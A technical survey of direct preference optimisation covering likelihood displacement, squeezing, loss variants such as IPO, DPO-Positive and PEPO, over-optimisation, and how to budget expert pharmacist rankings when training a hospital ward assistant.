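*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even though the loss is also falling. The lost probability must go to other answers. Displacement is *benign* if those answers are about as good as the chosen ones, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

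Their simplest experiment used one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

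The cause is how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A DPO step on one-token answers moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a simplified example, token vectors have just two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis.

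| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 |

The direction of the step is "No" minus "Never", or (−0.5, −1). The step raises "No" by 1.25 relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But "Never" expresses negation more strongly than "No", so the step also reduces negation, which raises "Yes" relative to both.

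For longer answers, Razin and colleagues show that the model's internal vectors at each position matter too. They propose the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $S_c$ is the sum of those vectors over the chosen answer and $S_r$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of $S_c$. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the further the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts the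 changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

Safety training with DPO can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and always labelled a refusal as better than a harmful answer. The model was already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

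Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. A project with 3,000 pairs would keep only 150 to 450 of them and discard most of its pharmacists' work. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still counts displacement as a critical problem, but argues that the discarded pairs may contain useful information even if a margin-based loss handles them badly.

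### How one training step changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a complementary explanation. *Learning dynamics* is the study of how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others. For small steps, they split the change into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

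Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x_o$ is the prompt under observation. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push from the training example, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the training example and the observed one are under the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ depends on the model's current probabilities. Because of $\mathcal{K}$, SFT also raises the probability of answers similar to the training example. DPO's downward push on the rejected answer has a different side effect, which Ren and Sutherland call *squeezing*.

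Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step penalises only the last, the rejected token. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After one large step, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, while the two middle tokens lost about nine between them, all of which went to the most probable token. If the chosen answer is one of the middle tokens, the push against the rejected answer can lower the chosen answer's probability by more than the push in its favour raises it. The effect is worst when the rejected answer is already improbable.

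Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of answers that the models had not written themselves. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63. A model in this state gives more and more probability to the output it was already most likely to produce, and may start to repeat phrases.

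This is another reason to use on-policy candidates, which are rarely improbable. They don't fully prevent the problem, though, since it also occurred in the refusal experiment, where the answers were on-policy but too similar to each other.

Later papers offer further explanations. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because the downward push makes errors grow fastest there. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability but which still produce a sizeable gradient.

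### Answers that differ by one dose

Expert rankings tend to contain pairs of nearly identical answers, which are the kind that cause displacement. The pharmacist's two best candidate answers may differ by one clause, and an answer may differ from its hand-corrected copy by a single number.

Suppose the chosen answer recommends 250 mg and the rejected one 500 mg. The training signal begins at the dose, where the two number tokens probably have similar vectors, much like "No" and "Never". Training will make 250 mg more likely relative to 500 mg, but some of the probability could go to 125 mg or 1,000 mg, which no pharmacist has ranked. Nobody seems to have tested this with doses, and a model that represents the two numbers very differently would simply learn to prefer 250 mg.

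The finding that edit distance does not predict displacement is only mildly reassuring, because the UltraFeedback pairs came from different models and few of them can have been as similar as an answer and its corrected copy. Filtering by CHES score might remove the pairs that differ only in the dose, so it would be safer to keep them and check the result. At each point where a pair differs, developers can list the tokens whose probability has risen most since the start of training. If the list includes a dose that appears in neither answer, a pharmacist should review it.

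### When a fall is harmless

Sometimes a chosen answer should become less likely. In the toy example with beta at 1, the ideal policy lowers C from 30% to 14%, even though C is the chosen answer in the pair (C, D). The probability it loses goes to A and B, which are better answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a more general argument, according to which DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the chosen answers. For answers drawn at random from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

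$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Any change in the policy's output distribution makes its divergence from the reference model positive, which lowers the average log-probability the policy gives to answers drawn from the reference model. Chosen answers do not inevitably become less likely, because they are better than random draws and can become more likely while the others become less likely. But when developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers, the reference model learns to produce similar text, so the argument nearly applies to the chosen answers too. This fits the experiments, in which the probability of chosen answers fell further when training began with SFT on them.

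A model can also improve while good answers become less likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. With ordinary DPO, the correct solutions in the training data became less likely, yet accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. Razin and colleagues likewise think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes displacement as a form of over-optimisation that can still accompany better text, and proposes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two answers in a pair steady.

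If the probability of the chosen answers falls during training, that is a reason to read what the model now writes. If the model still gives the correct drug dose, for example, but words it differently, the fall is not a problem.

### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

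The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the SFT term, and $|y_c|$ is again the chosen answer's length. Some theorists also justify the term as a form of pessimism about answers that the data do not cover. With $\alpha$ at 1 and the same pairs, Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% on the mathematics problems, 11 points more than ordinary DPO, and the correct solutions became more likely. Running SFT first and then ordinary DPO gave only 60.3%, so the term has to be present during preference training. Three more rounds with fresh solutions raised accuracy to 81.6%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that this loss worked better than ordinary DPO in its own setting.

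Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that the SFT term outweighs the DPO term. With beta at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, they calculate that it pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as hard. However, their formula does not divide the SFT term by answer length. With that division, the SFT term's weight on a 100-token answer is 0.01, against 0.05 for the DPO term at the start of training. The two weights are equal at a margin of 2.2, and beyond that the SFT term's weight is larger. Developers who copy a value of $\alpha$ from another project therefore need to know which version of the formula it belongs to.

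As with any SFT on chosen answers, a hospital should apply the SFT term only to answers that a pharmacist has marked as acceptable. Hand-corrected answers meet that condition, so the term suits the pairs that differ by one dose.

### DPO-Positive and newer losses

*DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

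$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -r_c)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $r_c$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the original work used $\lambda$ values from 5 to 500. In the (A, D) example, when both answers become less likely, $r_c$ is −0.2. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 1.0, which cancels the whole margin.

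Cho and colleagues argue that this leaves the underlying imbalance in place. The logarithm drops without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a model can always lower the DPO loss by making the rejected answer less likely. Their *Bounded-DPO* replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. In an equal mixture, the mixed probability can't drop below half the reference model's, so with beta at 0.1 the rejected answer can contribute at most 0.07 to the margin. Nearly all further reduction in the loss has to come from making the chosen answer more likely.

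The next table shows these losses for the three outcomes for A and D. The SFT term assumes an answer of 100 tokens. The last row shows a simple baseline that Yang and colleagues tested, which treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected answer.

| Loss | A rises, D falls | Both fall | D stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 0.693 | 0.733 | 0.693 |
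| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.568 | 0.761 | 0.568 |
| Neutral reference | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.974 |

DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO both start training with a loss of 0.693. If both answers then become less likely, the loss does not improve under DPO-Positive and rises under Bounded-DPO. The SFT term changes the loss only slightly between the outcomes, and works instead by steadily pushing up the probability of the preferred answer. None of the three gives a higher loss when D stays ahead, so a loss that stops displacement may still leave the answers in the wrong order. Only the neutral reference gives a higher loss in that case, and in Yang and colleagues' test it did considerably worse than CPO, with a length-corrected win rate of 23.9% against 34.0%.

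Cho and colleagues compared the main candidates on Qwen2.5 models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
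| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but by a point or less, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The SFT term made no clear difference here, although it improved Pang and colleagues' results by 11 points on the same kind of problem. This model was far smaller and the pairs came from an existing dataset, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setting.

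Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also solves a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data is at least as good as those in it, the best policy for this weaker problem cuts the probability of every answer in the data to at most 37% of its original value. Other penalties avoid this. Their method, SquaredPO, divides an answer's implicit reward by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If A's probability stays the same and beta is 0.1, D's log-probability has to fall by 10 to produce a margin of 1.0 under DPO, but by only 1.7 under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results on standard tests.

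Other recent methods limit the downward push more directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens it once the rejected answer has become improbable. *ACPO* (2026) does something similar for models that handle images. The chosen answers' implicit reward rose briefly and then declined under DPO, but held steady under ACPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises the answer the reference model would give if it always picked the most probable token, which is the answer that squeezing makes more likely. This could make a hospital's model less accurate, because that answer will be correct for many questions.

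Ren and Sutherland's remedy needs no new loss. They first run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO no longer pushes down text that is already improbable. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, but after four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. In the ward example, though, this would mean teaching the model to recommend the full dose in D and then relying on DPO to undo it.

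## Over-optimisation when there are few pairs

Suppose the hospital trains on 500 ranked prompts for many passes. The loss on those prompts keeps falling, but the model's answers improve only for a while, then level off or get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It also happens with large datasets, but small ones add another cause. Most pairs have only one verdict, which training cannot distinguish from a unanimous one.

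### One verdict looks unanimous

Let $a$ be the share of pharmacists who prefer the chosen answer. In their study of ranking accuracy, Chen and colleagues show that a perfectly optimised policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by a factor that depends on beta and on $a$, the share of pharmacists who prefer the chosen answer. With beta at 0.1, the factor is about 58 when $a$ is 60% and about a million when $a$ is 80%. If all the pharmacists prefer the chosen answer, the factor has no limit, so the ideal policy never gives the rejected answer, however large beta is.

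When only one pharmacist judges a pair, the recorded share who prefer the chosen answer is always 100%. Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking this for a preference that everyone shares, because estimating the true share takes more raters. They note that most datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the combined verdict. A small panel can still miss disagreement. If 80% of pharmacists prefer A to C, a panel of three is unanimous 52% of the time, and a panel of five 33% of the time.

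Large datasets partly correct for this because similar choices recur. If the data contain hundreds of choices between an answer that gives only a dose and a more cautious one, and experts prefer the same type in 80% of them, the typical margin settles near 1.4. With only a few such pairs, the model can memorise each one, and the margins keep growing.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, tried an extreme case in which the policy had only three possible answers. They trained it on the three pairs from a complete ranking of those answers. DPO gave the top answer practically all the probability at every value of beta they tested. They also point out that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero, and that small datasets contain many such answers. These include the last answer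 in every expert ranking, since it loses every pair it appears in.

They suggest that the older method suffers less because its developers deliberately keep the reward model from fitting every verdict exactly, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model to restrain. Wills and colleagues assume that no preference is completely certain, and cap the model's scores, to prove how DPO's error shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

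### A fixed target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which gives the margin $m$ a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(m - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss rises again once the margin passes ½. If the experts split, with a fraction $a$ preferring the first answer, the targets of ½ and −½ average to a best margin of $a - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The table shows the factor by which each method's ideal policy multiplies the reference odds when there are only two answers.

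| Share preferring the chosen answer | DPO, beta = 0.1 | IPO, beta = 0.1 | DPO, beta = 0.5 | IPO, beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 | no limit | 2.7 |

With IPO, beta therefore still controls the distance from the reference model when every pair has a single verdict.

The fixed target also limits what training can correct. In the pair (A, D), the fluent wrong answer D starts with a log-probability 5 higher than A's. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target is a shift of exactly 5 in A's favour, so training stops when the two answers are equally likely. IPO also uses the same target for every pair, whether the experts unanimously rejected a dangerous dose or one pharmacist preferred a friendlier tone.

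The original experiments with IPO used only toy problems. *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared IPO with DPO on questions about clinical texts, using F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Although IPO behaves better in theory, DPO scored slightly higher with both T5-3B (74.3 against 73.4) and Flan-T5-3B (77.5 against 76.8).

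### How quality rises and falls during training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on over-optimisation in DPO, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss is zero once the margin reaches 1), with seven values of beta for each. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 new posts with those in the dataset.

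As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Runs with a small beta, which constrains the policy only loosely, often peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as they diverged further. The smallest model diverged furthest from the reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO diverged less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

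The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(u - v \log d)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are constants, and the peak is at $d = e^{u/v - 1}$. The formula halved the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence supports a hump more than this particular equation. Nor can developers calculate the peak in advance, because finding $u$ and $v$ requires win rates from several models on both sides of it.

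Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards predicted well which DPO models wrote better summaries. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

With 256 test posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six points, so any single result from this study is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurred across loss functions and model sizes, and when the researchers trained a Gemma model on Anthropic's conversations.

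The experiment does not test small datasets directly. A quarter of its data is 23,000 pairs, more than many expert projects will collect, and the model trained on each pair at most once. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a small dataset or repeated passes. A hospital with 3,000 pairs would need almost eight passes to make as many updates, and by then the model might also have memorised individual answers.

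### How many pairs are enough

Learning curves, which show quality at different dataset sizes, are more relevant to a hospital, though most of the available ones are rough. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the fewest pairs. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. In each pair, the chosen answer was the original lines and the rejected answer was the model's own attempt. They measured quality with chrF, which scores overlap with the original text.

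| Training pairs | Prompts | Best chrF | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65, not used in SFT | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 97 | 97, also used in SFT | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 325 | 65, not used in SFT | 41.46 | 0 |

The gains are no larger than the variation between repeated samples from a single model, which had a standard deviation of 0.28. With 325 pairs, the best result came before any preference training. The model was tiny by current standards, overlap with Shakespeare is a crude measure of quality, and the loss as stated in the paper omits the reference model. Still, the result is no reason to expect much from a hundred pairs in an open-ended task.

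In the clinical reading study, T5-3B's F1 generally rose as the training set grew from 500 to 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples. The MentalHospital evaluators improved clearly with about 765 pairs each, but each scored only one criterion and had already learned the format through SFT. A ward assistant has to answer questions about hundreds of drugs, so the same number of pairs would cover much less of its work.

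*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs. The models satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of the constraints in their instructions, so quadrupling the data made little difference. The researchers reached 20,000 pairs by sampling more answers to their prompts, which may be why the extra pairs didn't help.

*Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (2024) trained on growing shares of a dataset, drawn at random three times. More data generally helped, but the average improvement dipped at around 60% of the data and levelled off near the full dataset. Results also differed noticeably between draws, so a threshold that appears in a single run at each size may not appear with a different random subset.

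These figures don't establish a general minimum. A few hundred pairs can be enough for a narrow judgment that the model has already partly learned, while broader behaviour probably needs thousands. The hospital can measure how answer quality changes with the number of rankings by training on a quarter, half and all of them, with two or three random subsets at each of the smaller sizes. If the answers are still clearly better with all the rankings than with half, it is worth collecting more.

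With only a few dozen pairs, it may be better not to train at all. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) has a language model turn 10 to 50 pairs into a written specification, which then guides the answering model without changing its parameters. Averaged over seven datasets, answers guided by the specification beat a DPO model's answers in 64% of comparisons with 10 pairs and 62% with 50, though DPO usually did better on Anthropic's conversations. A Gemma model wrote the specifications and a Gemma model judged the answers, which may have biased the results in favour of the specifications.

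### Dividing a fixed budget

Pharmacists can use their time to rank answers to new prompts, rank more answers per prompt or rate the same answers again. Ranking eight answers to one prompt gives 28 pairs but can take 16 comparisons. Ranking four answers takes at most five, so ranking four answers to each of three prompts takes about as many comparisons as one ranking of eight. The three shorter rankings give only 18 pairs, but these cover three clinical questions instead of one.

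The experiments indirectly favour adding new prompts over sampling more answers to existing ones. Feng and Yang's 325 pairs reused 65 prompts, with several rejected answers for each, and brought no gain. *Reverse Preference Optimization* also added pairs by sampling more answers, with no measurable effect. Neither project used expert rankings, and in both the extra answers may have closely resembled those already in the data. Sampling more answers is still worthwhile when the model seldom gets the dose right.

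Chowdhury and colleagues' factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ allows a rough estimate of the value of repeat ratings. It is the number of noisy pairs that are worth one clean pair at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the hospital can collect 3,000 verdicts, either one each on 3,000 pairs or three each on 1,000 pairs, taking the majority. The table gives the equivalent number of clean pairs for each option.

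| Flip rate | 3,000 pairs, one verdict each | 1,000 pairs, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,920 | 891 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 627 |
| 30% | 480 | 323 |

Using each verdict on a new pair is better at every flip rate than collecting three verdicts per pair, because taking the majority of three never removes enough error to make up for having a third of the data. The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, that the loss corrects for them, and that each new pair is as informative as the last. It does not apply to disagreements between competent experts, which can be seen only when a pair has more than one verdict.

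*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) had three people judge every pair and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. This left about 11,000 pairs, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat its SFT version by 64 to 36 in side-by-side comparisons. The paper did not compare this method with using single judgements, so it is unclear whether the extra judgements were worth collecting.

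It would be reasonable to collect three rankings for a tenth of the prompts and one for each of the rest. With time for 3,000 rankings, this covers 2,500 prompts instead of 3,000. The prompts with three rankings can be used to estimate how often pharmacists disagree, and they should include the questions where an error is most dangerous.

### Answers that nobody compared

New prompts are valuable partly because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to answers in the data. Suppose one pharmacist prefers B to C, another prefers C to B, and the data contain nothing else about this prompt. The loss is lowest when the odds between B and C stay as they were before training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss is then equally low whether B and C share all the probability or nearly all of it has moved to a third answer that no expert has seen.

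Researchers tested this with a small network that chose a path through a branching tree, much as a language model chooses tokens. They ran SFT on three paths, then trained the network on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither the SFT data nor the preference data, and DPO's results varied widely between runs.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO amounts to ordinary linear regression when the policy scores answers by a weighted sum of features. A regression with fewer pairs than features has many exact solutions. These solutions all fit the training pairs but can score other answers differently, so IPO's fixed target for the margin does not determine those other scores.

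*Coverage* describes how well the data represent the answers that a policy might give. For one prompt, theorists measure it with a coefficient that is large if the policy often gives answers that are rare in the data:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose one in ten sampled answers is like A, and one in a thousand is like E, an odd answer. The coefficient is 10 for a policy that always gives A and 1,000 for one that always gives E. DPO's known guarantees depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, here 1,000, because a chance error in the estimated reward of E could lead training towards it. A better guarantee would depend only on the coefficient of the good policy.

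*Pessimism* makes such a guarantee possible. A pessimistic method lowers its estimate of an answer's reward when there is little evidence for it. If A and E have almost the same estimated reward, but A's estimate is based on fifty comparisons and E's on one, a pessimistic method chooses A. DPO does not adjust the estimates, so it would favour E if E's were slightly higher.

### PEPO

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that obtains pessimism from disagreement between models. PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a low-rank adapter on each. An adapter is a small set of additional parameters that modifies a frozen model, and here it adds about 1% to the model's size. Each adapter is trained with a DPO loss that requires slightly smaller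 margins than usual.

When the system writes an answer, every adapter gives a probability for each possible next token. PEPO takes the lowest probability given to each token and rescales these so they add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two adapters choosing a dose.

| Next token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mg | 60% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
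| 500 mg | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| 125 mg | 30% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Both adapters assign a high probability to 250 mg, so its probability rises. Each of the other doses is likely under only one adapter and loses most of its probability.

The researchers trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped substantially. With PEPO, it rose and then stayed level, provided there were enough adapters (three for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models). The next table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for PEPO and two other pessimistic methods, χ²PO and DPO with an SFT term, each at its best pass.

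| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The rival methods were at a disadvantage because their guarantees require knowing how likely each answer was under the process that generated the data. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, some of them proprietary. Barla and colleagues expect the gap to narrow when the answers come from the reference model. PEPO's main theoretical advantage therefore matters less for a hospital that samples candidate answers from its own reference model.

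UltraFeedback is also far larger than most expert datasets, and a small project may have too few pairs to split. With 3,000 pairs, two adapters would have 1,500 each and three would have 1,000. For Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, using more adapters than necessary lowered the win rate even with all of UltraFeedback to divide among them. The theoretical bound on the squared estimation error grows with the square of the number of parts, so splitting the data into three makes the bound nine times as large.

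For 1,000 prompts with four possible answers each, the theorem's guarantee would require splitting the 3,000 pairs into 45 parts, or 67 pairs per adapter, to hold with 95% confidence. The versions that worked in practice used two or three parts, so the experiments are better evidence for PEPO than the proof is.

A hospital that tries PEPO should divide the data by prompt. Otherwise, several adapters would train on pairs from the same ranking, and they could agree because they had all learned the same pharmacist's mistake. Even when the data is split by prompt, agreement doesn't protect against errors that run through the whole dataset, such as a habit of missing wrong doses in fluent answers. A project with fewer than a few thousand pairs would probably do better to train one model on all of them and stop early.

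### Beta, adapters and repeated passes

In theory, beta has no effect on the best solution when every verdict looks certain, yet Rafailov and colleagues found that it clearly affected how far their models moved. This is probably because training stops long before it reaches that solution. A larger beta gives the gradient more weight at first, but the weight falls sooner. Once the gap between two log-probabilities has shifted by 10, the weight is 0.027 with beta at 0.1 and 0.003 with beta at 0.5. Raising beta therefore helps restrain how far the model moves in a run of limited length, but it also leaves more of the reference model's confident errors in place.

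Low-rank adapters are a limited safeguard against over-optimisation. In Feng and Yang's supervised experiments on recognising paraphrases, adapters gave a smaller gap between training and test results than full training, but also lower accuracy (86.3% with the best adapter, compared with 89.2%). The DPO runs that over-optimised in the PEPO experiments also trained adapters, so small updates alone did not prevent the problem.

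Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on answer length. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest features first. A hospital that raises beta or uses a small adapter should therefore repeat its checks for shortcuts, such as favouring longer answers.

Repeated passes through a small dataset work less well than training on more data. With about 15 minutes of training, Feng and Yang's paraphrase model reached an F1 of 86.2 after two passes through 283,000 examples and 82.3 after ten passes through a tenth of them. With 2,830 examples and 40 passes, the loss was 0.033 on the training data and 0.770 on new data. These runs used supervised labels, but models memorise preference pairs in much the same way.

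However, the number of passes means little without the learning rate. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* used a learning rate of 1e-7 for six passes through its 11,000 pairs and still improved on SFT. The PEPO experiments used a rate a hundred times higher, but they trained adapters, which usually need higher rates than full training.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide to stopping

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. For DPO, this *validation loss* depends heavily on how confident the model is. Suppose the implicit rewards put 80% of held-out pairs in the right order, and all margins are equally large. The validation loss is 0.574 if the margins are 0.5, 0.500 if they are 1.4 and 0.649 if they are 3. The model orders every pair the same way in all three cases, so the loss rises from 0.500 to 0.649 only because the model is more confident about the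 pairs it gets wrong.

Validation loss is also measured on existing answers, while doctors will read new ones that the model generates. In the PEPO experiments, the model with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses went with better answers, so a developer who stopped at the minimum would have chosen a worse model. In other runs, the loss could keep falling after the answers have begun to get worse.

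Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping cannot solve over-optimisation, because developers cannot monitor answer quality during training. This is too pessimistic, since the researchers themselves measured win rates after every pass. Measuring win rates takes time and requires a judge, but a model trains quickly on a few thousand pairs, and developers can save it several times per pass and compare the versions afterwards.

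The hospital could have each saved version answer the same 100 held-out questions, use an AI judge to discard the clearly worse versions, and ask pharmacists to compare the rest blind. With 100 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences should not decide the choice. Among versions that perform about equally well, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is the safest option.

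The pharmacists should then judge the chosen model on questions that played no part in choosing it, because the best score is likely to be too high. If five versions are equally good and each has its own 100 comparisons, the best score will on average be almost six points too high by luck alone.

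## Results in medicine and other specialist fields

Most of the experiments so far used general questions and automatic judges. Trials in specialist fields are closer to the hospital's situation, but few of them start from expert rankings. More often a fixed rule decides which answer counts as chosen, for example by preferring the correct option in an exam to a wrong one, or the plan in a patient's record to the model's own. These trials can show whether DPO works on specialist material, but not what an expert's comparison of several answers adds.

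### Pairs built by rule

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, trained models to answer questions from people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. A language model wrote both answers in every pair. The researchers told it to write one friendly answer of 100 tokens in simple words, with no advice to take medicines or supplements. For the other, they told it to be rude and cold, use 200 tokens and complex terms, and prescribe. The friendly answer was always chosen, so no doctor, nurse or carer had to compare the two.

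Umucu and colleagues report that DPO improved factual accuracy as well as tone. But both instructions called for accurate terms, so the pairs give little direct training in accuracy, and a model could distinguish chosen from rejected answers by length or politeness alone. Answers that a pharmacist has to rank will seldom differ so obviously.

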